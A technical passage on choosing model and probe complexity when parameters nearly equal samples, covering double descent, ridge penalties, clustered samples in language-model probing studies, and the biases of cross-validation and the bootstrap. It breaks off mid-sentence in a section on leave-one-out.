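# Choosing model and probe complexity when parameters are nearly as many as samples

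## What is being chosen, and why the ratio of parameters to samples matters

Model selection means using data to decide how large and how flexible a statistical model should be. When samples far outnumber the model's parameters, most reasonable methods lead to much the same predictions. When there are about as many parameters as samples, or more, a model can fit its data almost perfectly and still predict badly, and the usual methods for choosing its size become unreliable. Researchers who study the internals of language models often work in this range.

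Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's internal activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. She records the 4,096 activations at one layer for each of 300 labelled sentences, then fits a linear classifier with one weight per activation. It gets all 300 right. She then shuffles the labels, so that they are unrelated to the sentences, and fits again. The new classifier also gets all 300 right. The first perfect score is therefore not evidence that the activations distinguish true sentences from false ones, because a linear classifier with more weights than sentences can fit almost any labelling. For random labels, *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the average limit at twice as many points as dimensions.

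Real labels are just as easy to fit perfectly in training. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a flat boundary that separated the training data without error in 152 of the 168 cases. The difference between real and shuffled labels appears on new sentences. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.488 on evaluation data, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for those trained on real labels. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In one case, the shuffled version still reached 0.622 at the best layer, which illustrates how picking the best of many candidates raises a score by itself.

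### The vocabulary

A sample is one observed case, such as one flat with its floor area and rent, and n is the number of independent samples. A parameter is a number that the fitting procedure adjusts, and p is the number of parameters. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs, and least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Predicting rent from floor area takes two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Noise is the part of the outcome that the inputs don't determine, such as a discount from a landlord in a hurry to let the flat.

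Suppose the true rent is 10 euros per square metre, plus noise, and the data are two flats, one of 40 square metres at 430 euros and one of 50 at 490. The line through them has a slope of 6 and an intercept of 190. Its training error, the error on the data used to fit it, is zero. For a flat of 100 square metres, the line predicts 790 euros, but the true rent is about 1,000. Prediction error is the expected size of such misses on new flats from the same market. Here the number of samples n and the number of parameters p are both 2, and the noise (30 euros too much on one flat, 10 too little on the other) has lowered the slope from 10 to 6.

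A ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero by adding their squared length, multiplied by a strength λ (lambda), to the squared error being minimized. For a single sample with an input of 1 and an outcome of 6, least squares with no intercept gives a coefficient of 6. Adding a ridge penalty with λ = 1 reduces the coefficient to 3, the value that minimizes the sum of the squared error and the penalty.

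A probe, like the classifier of true and false sentences above, is a small predictor trained on a network's frozen activations to read out some property. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to see what each layer contributes.

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity assumed to drive many observed ones. For example, one general ability might drive a model's scores on twenty benchmarks. The number of factors is the rank of the model. If three systems score 20 and 40, 30 and 60, and 35 and 70 on two tests, the second score is always double the first, so one number per system reproduces the whole table and the rank is one. A noisy table is only approximately low rank. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* in which two hidden quantities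 drove 1,024 network features. After training with a penalty on the weights, two directions carried 99.57% of the variance in those features. In an untrained network of the same size, the top two directions carried about 25%.

### The decisions

The analyst chooses how many features or factors to keep, how strong a penalty to apply, which family of probe to use, which layer to read, and how large to make a network. These choices change the number of parameters, p, by very different amounts.

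Adding a feature to a regression adds one parameter, but adding a latent factor adds many. In a table of 50 models by 20 benchmarks, each factor adds 20 loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on it) and 50 scores (how much of it each model has). The choice of probe family can change the parameter count even more. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares several families at predicting whether a word is singular or plural from 512-dimensional activations. A linear probe with an intercept has 513 parameters, while a full quadratic probe, which also weighs every product of two activations, has 131,841. Their balanced accuracies were 0.919 and 0.917, so the extra parameters did not improve accuracy on this task. They might help with a property that the activations encode nonlinearly.

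The choice of layer doesn't change the number of parameters if the probe reads one layer at a time. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also allows the probe to read all layers concatenated, which would require 131,072 weights for a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations each. The number of parameters also depends on network size. A network with 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output has 5,201 parameters, and doubling the hidden layer roughly doubles that number.

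Unlike the other choices, the penalty doesn't change p. It lowers the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how strongly the fitted values follow the training data, so a heavily penalised probe with 4,096 weights can behave like a much smaller one. But trying different penalty strengths adds candidates. Gao and colleagues tried 100 at every layer, which makes 2,800 candidate probes for a 28-layer network on a single dataset.

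### Why the ratio matters more than the size

A probe with 4,096 weights isn't large or small in itself. Fitted to 300 sentences it has a ratio p/n of about 14, and fitted to 400,000 it has a ratio of about 0.01. Arlot and Celisse (2010), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, give the standard approximation for least squares, with σ² for the variance of the noise:

prediction error above the noise ≈ approximation error + σ² × p/n

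Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best model of this form. It falls or stays the same as a model gains parameters. The second term is the error from estimating those parameters from noisy data, and it depends on the parameter count only through the ratio of parameters to samples. Estimating 10 parameters from 100 samples adds 0.1σ², as does estimating 400 parameters from 4,000 samples. The approximation works well when a model has far fewer parameters than samples. Near p = n, the true estimation error rises far above the approximation and peaks.

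The evidence from real activations is weaker than the theory. Gao and colleagues varied n in six steps and found that a predictor based on the ratio tracked the probe's accuracy on unseen data, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 across 12 settings. These results fit the theory, but they kept p fixed within each setting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a lower ratio from the effect of more samples. Each correlation is also the highest over a grid of penalties.

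*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of forward-looking representations in language models, shows how a shortage of samples can distort a conclusion. One of its control scores rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the number of training cases went from about 218 to 421 to 852. Anyone who stopped at 218 might have concluded that the probe didn't work. The study's original probe read 5,376-dimensional activations and had 2,625 training cases, or about 2 dimensions per case. However, those cases came from 226 families, so the ratio is about 24 if each family, rather than each case, counts as one sample.

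### Which samples count

Two samples are independent when the noise in one carries no information about the noise in the other. Ten paraphrases of one sentence are far from independent, because they share a topic, a difficulty, usually a label, and any peculiarities of the original.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to prompts written from templates. If samples come in clusters of average size m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a cluster, then

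effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 300 sentences are 30 originals with ten versions each. They count as 300 independent samples at ρ = 0, about 55 at ρ = 0.5, and 30 at ρ = 1. For the same 4,096-weight probe, the ratio of parameters to samples therefore rises from about 14 to 75 to 137. Strictly, the formula applies to the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough figure for a fitted probe. The cautious choice is to use the number of clusters, here 30, as the sample size.

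The size of this effect varies a lot between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors (the typical sampling error of an average score) with and without allowance for clusters. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives the number of independent questions they are worth. MGSM's 2,500 questions were worth about 700, so each set of ten translations was worth nearly three questions. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the ratio was 3.05 and 9,622 questions were worth about 1,030. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

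Automatic text generation can produce far more rows than independent samples. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) describes data for a classifier of medical urgency in Kinyarwanda, made by a program that wrapped each authored sentence in varying openers, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence became 446 rows with the same label, which Bayizere counts as one observation. An evaluation set of 17,942 rows came from nine sentences, too few to support any conclusion. Repeated sampling from a language model creates the same gap, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every resulting answer as one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting rows would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

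The right unit also depends on the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that drew five responses to each of 328 prompts. On four of the prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Because the published count is of prompts, it supports a rate per prompt but not a rate per response, even though there were 1,640 responses.

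Splitting related samples between the training and test sets can invalidate a test on held-out data, because the test set then contains near-copies of training samples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found AUROC values close to 1.0 in a control designed to contain no meaningful signal, and traced them to duplicate activations on both sides of the split. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), however, keeping all variants of a problem on one side changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models, though detection there was already nearly perfect. An analyst can't tell in advance how much the split will matter, and grouping related samples takes little effort.

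### Three aims

An analyst may want to predict new cases, find the true number of factors, or show that a network represents something. The right model for the same data can depend on the aim.

When effects are weak, the model that predicts best may not be the true model. For example, an input in the true model might contribute only 0.005 to the outcome's variance, with noise of variance 1. Leaving it out adds 0.005 to the expected squared prediction error, while estimating its coefficient adds about 1/n. With 100 samples, estimation adds 0.01, so predictions improve if the analyst leaves the input out. With 1,000 samples, it adds only 0.001, so including the input is better. Arlot and Celisse judge a procedure for prediction by its error compared with the best available candidate, and a procedure for identification by its probability of picking the true model as n grows. They cite a proof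 by Yang (2005) that in regression no procedure can be certain to find the true model in the long run and also achieve the best possible worst-case rate for prediction. Identification also assumes that the true model is among the candidates, which is not the case in many settings.

Showing that a network represents something takes more than an accurate probe, because a probe can predict well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once it had about 100 features. At 1,024 features, the probe was equally accurate on the untrained network and on one trained with a weight penalty, but the hidden quantities accounted for about 20% of the feature variance in the untrained network and 99% in the trained one.

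When a contrast set is small, even a random direction can separate the classes well. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested a probe on 170 claims that a language model had extracted from altered biographies. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, but random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same claims.

The third aim therefore needs a comparison. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label that only the probe itself can learn. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines selectivity as performance on the real task minus performance on the control task, and notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones. If the aim is only prediction, the nonlinear probe is the better choice when it is more accurate on new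 data, but for a claim about representation, a linear probe with slightly lower accuracy and much higher selectivity is better. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is that a failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the network.

### The order of work

The analyst first settles her aim and counts her independent samples, because every later choice depends on them. She then uses the count to work out p/n, the ratio of parameters to samples. If the ratio is anywhere near one, she needs to understand why prediction error peaks there before she trusts any comparison of model sizes. She can then compare candidates, such as different numbers of latent factors, by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into a part for fitting and a part for testing, or by criteria that need only a single fit. For a probe, she checks whether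 she has enough labelled examples before she tunes the penalty, the dimension and the layer, because tuning can't make up for too few labels. The same tools apply to capability factors in benchmark scores, and to the size of small networks and of sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express activations through a large set of features, few of them active at once). Reporting comes last, and she has to account for every candidate she tried.

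## Why fit keeps improving while prediction gets worse

Least squares with independent features is simple enough that both kinds of error have exact formulas. Suppose that each of p features follows its own Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outcome is a weighted sum of these features plus noise of variance 1. The analyst fits all p features, so no part of the signal is missing from her model. Averaged over many possible datasets,

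expected training error = 1 − p/n

expected prediction error = 1 + p/(n − p − 1)

The second formula holds up to p = n − 2. Someone who knew the true weights would have an error of 1 in both cases, because nobody can predict the noise. For 100 samples the formulas give:

| Features p | Expected training error | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 5.21 |
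| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 24.75 |

Every row describes a true model with that many features, so the growth in prediction error comes only from having more weights to estimate.

The first formula follows from treating the 100 outcomes as a single point in a 100-dimensional space. Weighted sums of p features can reach only a flat p-dimensional part of that space, and least squares picks the reachable point closest to the outcomes. The signal lies in the flat part, so the fit captures all of it. The noise points in a random direction, and on average a share p/n of its squared length also lies in the flat part. The fit captures that share too, which leaves an expected training error of 1 − p/n. Adding a feature therefore lowers the expected training error by 1/n, even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

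At p = n, the flat part fills the whole space, so the training error is zero. This is the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size that can fit the training data exactly.

### Dividing by a small variation

The two flats from the previous section show how prediction goes wrong. The noise in their rents differed by 40 euros. Since their sizes differed by 10 square metres, this lowered the slope by 4, from 10 to 6. If the flats had measured 40 and 41 square metres, the same noise would have lowered the slope by 40, to −30. The line would still fit both flats exactly, but it would predict a rent of −1,370 euros for a flat of 100 square metres.

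With many features, the same thing happens to combinations of them. Each feature may vary a lot in the sample, but when p is close to n, some weighted combination hardly varies at all. Such a combination is a direction in feature space, and s² is its squared variation summed over the sample. Least squares divides by s to estimate the coefficient along that direction. This also divides the noise by s, which adds 1/s² times the noise variance to the expected squared error. With 100 samples and 10 features, the smallest s² is around 50, so no direction adds much more than 0.02 times the noise variance. With 95 features, the smallest s² is usually a small fraction of 1, and that direction alone adds several times the noise variance.

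We can calculate the exact total one feature at a time. A feature's coefficient depends only on the part that the other p − 1 features can't reproduce. This leftover part has n − p + 1 dimensions, so its squared length averages 91 when p = 10 but only 6 when p = 95. The noise adds the reciprocal of that squared length to the coefficient's squared error, and for Gaussian features the reciprocal averages 1/(n − p − 1). Multiplying by the number of coefficients gives a total of p/(n − p − 1), which is 95/4 = 23.75 when p = 95.

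*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) credits this formula to Breiman and Freedman (1983) and adds that the expected error is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1. Any single dataset still gives a finite error, but the average is infinite because a few datasets have almost no variation in some direction, which makes their errors enormous.

Training error doesn't reveal this problem because a badly wrong coefficient has little effect on the training samples, which hardly vary in that direction. It causes large errors on new samples, which vary much more in that direction. Statisticians therefore distinguish fixed-X error, measured on fresh outcomes at the training inputs, from random-X error, measured at new inputs. In this setting, the fixed-X error is 1 + p/n, or 1.95 at p = 95, while the random-X error is 24.75. The σ² × p/n approximation in the previous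 section fails near the threshold because it is the fixed-X result. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) proves that for least squares, moving to new inputs increases both the systematic part of the error and the part due to noise.

The peak doesn't depend on independent Gaussian features, which are used for convenience. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) notes that they often have little practical use. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2022) show that below the threshold, correlated features lead to the same limit in large samples, as long as they are linear mixtures of independent quantities. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives corresponding formulas for noisy data with features built from waves.

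### Past the threshold

When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of these vectors. For one sample with an outcome of 6 and two features both equal to 1, the coefficients (6, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 3) all fit, and (3, 3) is the shortest. Gradient descent also reaches the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps, because every step is a combination of the training inputs.

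For p of at least n + 2, the theorem of Belkin and colleagues gives

expected prediction error = 1 + n/(p − n − 1) + |β|² (1 − n/p)

where |β|² is the squared length of the true coefficients, which here equals the variance of the signal. With 100 samples and |β|² = 4:

| Features p | Added by noise | Added by lost signal | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 25.00 | 0.19 | 26.19 |
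| 110 | 11.11 | 0.36 | 12.47 |
| 150 | 2.04 | 1.33 | 4.37 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 4.01 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 4.71 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 5.

Noise adds less prediction error as p grows because the coefficient vector gets shorter. In the one-sample example, a single feature needs a coefficient of 6, which has squared length 36. With two features the coefficients are (3, 3), with squared length 18, and with three they are (2, 2, 2), with squared length 12. If the outcome of 6 was pure noise, these squared lengths are also the expected squared errors it causes at a new input with independent features. Hastie and colleagues give this as the reason the error falls again.

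The lost signal grows as p rises above n because the minimum-norm solution is a combination of the n training inputs. It therefore lies in an n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space and captures on average only a share n/p of |β|².

This second fall in error is known as double descent. Usually the error first falls as useful features enter the model, climbs to a peak at the threshold, and then falls again. The tables above show no first fall because all of the signal is in the model from the start. The name dates from 2019, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak through earlier work on minimum-norm regression and related classifiers, including curves that Duin obtained on real data.

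The peak in prediction error depends on the sample size relative to the size of the model, so it also appears when p stays fixed and n grows. More data can therefore make predictions worse. With 100 features and |β|² = 4, the expected error is 4.02 at 50 samples, 11.4 at 90 and 2.01 at 200. If the 4,096 activations in the earlier example were independent, an unpenalised least-squares probe would have an error of about 4.3 with 1,000 labelled sentences and about 43 with 4,000.

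### When the second descent beats the first

In the setting of the tables, the minimum-norm fit never beats least squares on 10 features that contain all of the signal. Its lowest error is 4.01, compared with 1.11 for least squares. Hastie and colleagues show that the same holds in large samples for independent features that contain the whole signal. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm fit on such features beats predicting zero only if the signal has more variance than the noise and p/n is above |β|²/(|β|² − 1), when the noise variance is 1. For |β|² = 4, p/n must be above 4/3.

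The second descent can reach a lower error than the first when the model misses part of the signal and each new feature recovers some of it. Hastie and colleagues model the missing share as (1 + p/n)^−a, so a larger a means that early features recover more. They show that the lowest error lies past the threshold whenever the signal has more variance than the noise and a is at most 1 plus the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. The lowest error can also lie past the threshold when a is above this limit. In one of their examples, the signal has five times the variance of the noise, which puts the limit at 1.2, and a is 1.5. Their formula gives a lowest error of about 5.93 before the threshold, at p/n near 0.1, and about 5.33 past it, at p/n near 3.5. Predicting zero gives an error of 6, so neither model is much use.

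In their strongest case for very large models, the features are noisy readings of a few hidden quantities. Each extra feature adds another reading, and the reading errors average out. In their examples, the prediction error past the threshold keeps falling as features are added and is lowest when p is many times n. A network's activations are probably closer to this case than to independent features, as they were in the trained network that Kutluozen and colleagues simulated.

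The analyst's knowledge of the features also matters. Belkin and colleagues consider 100 available features, 40 samples, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If she adds features in random order, the lowest error is about 0.67, with all 100 in the model, and no model below the threshold improves on the error of 1.04 she would get with no features. Suppose instead that she knows which features matter most and adds those first, and that the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j², where j is a feature's rank. The formula then gives a lowest error of about 0.12, with 14 features, so knowing the order reduces error far more here than the second descent does.

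### How a ridge penalty removes the peak

The peak comes from dividing by very small s², and a ridge penalty prevents that division. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, write the expected error of ridge regression as a sum over directions. With noise variance 1 it is the average over datasets of

1 + Σ [s² + λ²|β|²/p] / (s² + λ)²

The s² in the numerator is the effect of noise, and the other term is the signal lost by shrinking the coefficients. Without a penalty, noise contributes 1/s², which grows without limit as s approaches zero. With a penalty, it contributes s²/(s² + λ)², which is largest at s² = λ, where it equals 1/(4λ). If λ is 24, noise adds at most about 0.01 in any direction, however little the sample varies along it.

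The penalty that minimises the expected error is λ = pσ²/|β|², where σ² is the noise variance. With p = 95 features, |β|² = 4 and σ² = 1, λ is 23.75. Some software divides the squared error by n before adding the penalty, so with n = 100 samples the equivalent λ is 0.2375.

The large-sample formula of Hastie and colleagues gives tuned ridge an error of about 2.40 at p = 90, 2.48 at p = 95, 2.56 at p = 100 and 2.64 at p = 105. Without the penalty, the error is 24.75 at p = 95, infinite at p = 100 and 26.19 at p = 105. The tuned error still rises slowly because, in this setting, a larger p spreads the same signal over more weights.

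Nakkiran and colleagues also consider a fixed truth that larger models capture more fully. They prove that with independent Gaussian features, the error of tuned ridge regression never rises as the model grows or as samples are added. The result for added samples also holds for any fixed penalty above the best one, so too strong a penalty may reduce accuracy but doesn't bring back the peak. However, they construct a case with non-Gaussian data and uneven noise in which adding samples raises the error of even a tuned fit.

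Tuning the penalty also changes which model size is best. In Hastie and colleagues' example where the model misses part of the signal, tuned ridge regression has its lowest error around p = n, where the unpenalised fit is worst. When the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities and p is far above n, the best penalty is close to zero, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

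An analyst doesn't know |β|² and has to choose λ from the data. One way is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a fit to all the other samples predicts each one. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for independent features, the λ chosen this way does as well as the best λ in large samples.

### Effective degrees of freedom

The effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values follow the training data, also have an exact formula. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the standard definition, where yᵢ is an outcome and ŷᵢ its fitted value:

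df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

For least squares with p at most n and no redundant features, this equals p. For ridge regression it is

df = Σ s²/(s² + λ)

summed over the directions. A direction with s² far above λ counts as almost one parameter, and a direction with s² far below λ counts as almost none. The ridge fit to a single sample in the previous section, with an input of 1 and λ = 1, has 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 degrees of freedom. The tuned ridge fit with 95 features has about 60. A tuned fit with 1,000 features, 100 samples and the same signal has about 79.

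Degrees of freedom are useful for correcting the training error. Efron proved that the fixed-X error exceeds the training error by 2σ² × df/n on average. For least squares with noise variance 1, the training error is 1 − p/n, and adding 2p/n gives the fixed-X error of 1 + p/n.

Past the threshold, degrees of freedom stop being informative. A fit that passes through every training outcome has ŷᵢ = yᵢ, so it has n degrees of freedom however many features it uses. The minimum-norm fits with 110 and 1,000 features both have 100 degrees of freedom, but their prediction errors are 12.47 and 4.71. The classical theory measures error at the training inputs (fixed-X error), where the two fits are equally good. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019, first version) calculate that the fixed-X error in excess of the noise grows as σ² × p/n up to the threshold and stays at σ² beyond it.

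### What counts as a parameter

The standard account of double descent measures complexity by the number of parameters, and holds that error can fall again as a model becomes more complex. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) disputes this, arguing that complexity stops growing at the threshold and that parameters added beyond it serve a different purpose.

In linear regression with p > n features, the minimum-norm solution gives exactly the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step finds the n directions in which the training inputs vary, using only the inputs. The second fits a coefficient for each direction by ordinary least squares. A model with 1,000 features and 100 samples therefore fits 100 coefficients, and the other 900 features only help to build better directions.

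Curth and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and randomly generated features. They separately varied the number of directions the regression fits and the number of excess features, which are used only to build those directions. Fitting more directions with the excess fixed produced the familiar U-shaped error curve, while adding excess features with the number of directions fixed steadily lowered the error. The double-descent curve appeared when they first increased the number of directions and then, at p = n, switched to increasing the excess. Switching earlier moved or removed the peak, and switching back and forth produced several peaks. They found the same pattern in decision trees, where the double-descent curve comes from growing a single tree to its full size and then averaging more trees.

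The standard account can fairly be defended for linear regression. The minimum-norm rule is the same on both sides of the threshold, because below it the least-squares solution is unique and therefore the shortest. An analyst who keeps adding features never switches methods, and her error still peaks near p = n. Moving the peak requires a different procedure that limits the number of fitted directions. Curth and colleagues describe their work as complementary to the theory of the peak. Both sides accept the error formulas but disagree about whether a model with more parameters than samples is more complex than a smaller one.

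Curth and colleagues propose counting a model's effective parameters at new inputs. Each prediction of a linear method is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The effective count is the number of training samples, n, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the new inputs. When they plot the error in their experiments against this count instead of the raw number of parameters, p, the curve is U-shaped and has no second descent.

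With noise variance 1, the count is n times the part of the prediction error that comes from noise, so it follows from the formulas above. With 100 samples, it is about 11 for 10 features, 2,375 for 95, 101 for 200 and 11 again for 1,000. By this measure, the fits with 10 and 1,000 features are equally complex, but their prediction errors are 1.11 and 4.71 because the count leaves out how much signal a fit misses.

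Patil and colleagues point out the same restriction and offer a broader measure. They define a model's degrees of freedom as the number of features d at which ordinary least squares would have the same gap between training error and error at new inputs. One version of the measure includes the signal the model misses, and another counts only the noise. In their illustration with 100 samples and up to 300 features, the noise-only version fell once there were more than 100 features. The model that predicted best had more features than samples but relatively few degrees of freedom by this measure.

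## Cross-validation when parameters nearly equal samples

The error formulas in the previous section depend on the noise variance and signal strength, which an analyst doesn't know. She instead estimates prediction error from the data, usually by K-fold cross-validation. She splits the n samples into K equal parts, fits the model on K − 1 of them and measures its error on the remaining part. She does this K times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the errors.

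Each of these fits uses only n(1 − 1/K) samples. The average therefore estimates the error of a model with a higher ratio of parameters to samples than the one she will use:

ratio in each fold = p/n × K/(K − 1)

K-fold cross-validation fits each model on only n(1 − 1/K) samples, so the ratio of parameters to training samples is 1.25 times p/n with 5 folds and 1.11 times p/n with 10. This increase hardly matters far from the interpolation threshold, but it can determine the result near the threshold, because the estimated error peaks at p = n(1 − 1/K) and the true error peaks at p = n.

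### A worked example

As before, there are 100 samples with independent Gaussian features and noise of variance 1. Each fit in 10-fold cross-validation uses 90 samples, so replacing 100 with 90 in the error formulas gives the expected cross-validation estimate. The table shows this estimate for several model sizes, with a signal of variance |β|² = 4.

| Features p | True error | Leave-one-out | 10-fold | 5-fold |
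|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.28 | 2.72 |
| 80 | 5.21 | 5.44 | 9.89 | infinite |
| 90 | 11.00 | 12.25 | infinite | 10.33 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 11.40 | 6.01 |
| 110 | 12.47 | 11.30 | 6.46 | 4.85 |
| 150 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.13 | 4.03 |
| 200 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.07 |

With 80 features, the 20-fold cross-validation estimate (not in the table) has an expected value of 6.71. The 5-fold estimate has no finite expected value in this case, because each fit estimates 80 coefficients from 80 samples.

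At 100 features, 5-fold cross-validation instead underestimates the error. The full fit has no finite expected error, but cross-validation gives about 5.2 + 0.2|β|², or 6.01 here. Suppose 80 features carry the whole signal and another 20 are irrelevant. An analyst who compares the two sizes by 5-fold cross-validation will reject the 80-feature model and add the 20 irrelevant features, even though the full fit has its worst expected error at 100 features.

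Just past the threshold, cross-validation underestimates the error because removing samples moves the fit away from the peak. At 110 features, all three estimates are too low, and the 5-fold estimate is less than half the true error. This differs from the common description of cross-validation as slightly pessimistic, which is based on its fits having less data than the final one.

The shift does less harm when the comparison includes a much smaller model that works. If the first 10 features hold all of the signal, the whole table describes a single problem, and every column is lowest at 10 features. Cross-validation then ranks the best model first, although many of its estimates are wrong.

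Below the threshold, K-fold cross-validation multiplies the part of the error above the noise by about (1 − p/n)/(1 − p/n − 1/K). Keeping this factor at or below 1.25 requires at least 5/(1 − p/n) folds, which is 10 folds at p/n = 0.5, 25 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.9.

A well-chosen ridge penalty removes most of the problem because it removes the peak in test error. With 80 features, the large-sample formula of Hastie and colleagues gives an error of 2.24 for a tuned ridge fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation would give 2.25, 10-fold 2.39 and 5-fold 2.56, so the estimates are only mildly pessimistic. With 100 features, the true error is 2.56 and the 5-fold estimate is 2.90.

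If the software divides the squared error by the number of samples before adding the penalty, the analyst should multiply her chosen λ by (K − 1)/K before the final fit.

### Logistic regression and the bootstrap

Most probes use logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no label. Park and Lee (2026) prove in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* that the same shift occurs for logistic regression. They assume Gaussian predictors with any covariance, a correctly specified logistic model with some real signal, no penalty, and a ratio p/n that converges to a positive constant as n grows. Under these assumptions, the K-fold cross-validation estimate converges to the performance of a model fit at a ratio of p/n × K/(K − 1).

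The result holds only while that higher ratio stays below the point at which the two classes become linearly separable. Above that point, the logistic coefficients grow without limit and no finite fit exists. For balanced labels unrelated to the features, this happens at p/n = 0.5, the limit of two points per dimension from the first section. It happens at a lower ratio when the features carry signal about the labels. If p/n = 0.45 and there is no signal, a finite fit exists on the full data, but 5-fold cross-validation trains on only 80% of the samples, which raises the ratio to 0.56 and leaves the training folds without finite fits.

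Park and Lee's simulations of K-fold cross-validation stop at p/n = 0.2, well below the threshold, so the claim about behaviour near the threshold depends on the proof. In ten simulated settings, the 10-fold estimate of the AUC (also called the AUROC) was on average 0 to 0.011 too low.

Many analysts, especially in medicine, use the bootstrap instead of cross-validation. They draw n samples with replacement, refit the model, and repeat this many times. In Harrell's version, they score each refit on its own resample and on the original data. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much training performance overstates performance on new data, and they subtract it from the training performance of the original fit.

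A typical bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the distinct samples, which raises the ratio of parameters to distinct samples by a factor of 1.58. Repeated samples also count several times, both in the fit and in its score. Neither distortion matters when p/n is close to zero. Park and Lee prove that the corrected estimate can remain biased at a fixed positive p/n, however many resamples the analyst draws, because averaging removes only the randomness of resampling.

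In one simulation with 1,000 patients, 200 predictors and a weak signal, the fitted model had an AUC of 0.524 on new patients. The bootstrap-corrected estimate was 0.081 too high on average, so a nearly useless model appeared to have an AUC of about 0.6. The 10-fold cross-validation estimate had an average error of zero to three decimal places. Adding patients didn't reduce the bootstrap bias when the ratio of predictors to patients (p/n) stayed the same. At p/n = 0.1 and the same weak signal, the bias was 0.046 with both 1,000 and 2,000 patients.

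A common way to build a confidence interval is to take percentiles of the bootstrap training performance and shift them by the estimated optimism. As n grows with p/n fixed, the interval narrows around a value that generally isn't the true performance, in which case its coverage falls to zero. At p/n = 0.1, nominal 95% intervals for the AUC covered the true value in 5% of simulations with 600 patients and 1% with 1,200. When the signal was weaker, none of the intervals covered the true value.

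How much bias remains depends on the measure. Park and Lee computed the limit for 48 combinations of prevalence, signal and ratio. In the 38 combinations where bootstrap refits exist, the AUC bias was always upward and reached 0.101. The bias in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, was always below 5% of the score.

The same thing happened on hospital records with ordinary clinical measurements, so it doesn't seem to depend on the Gaussian assumption. With 34 predictors, the average bias in the AUC was 0.001 for 1,700 patients, 0.017 for 340 and 0.076 for 170. In the smallest samples, about half of the bootstrap refits failed.

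### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out changes the ratio least, and for least squares and ridge regression it takes only one fit. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value for sample i and eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ its residual. The leverage hᵢᵢ is the amount by which ŷᵢ moves when yᵢ moves by 1. Then

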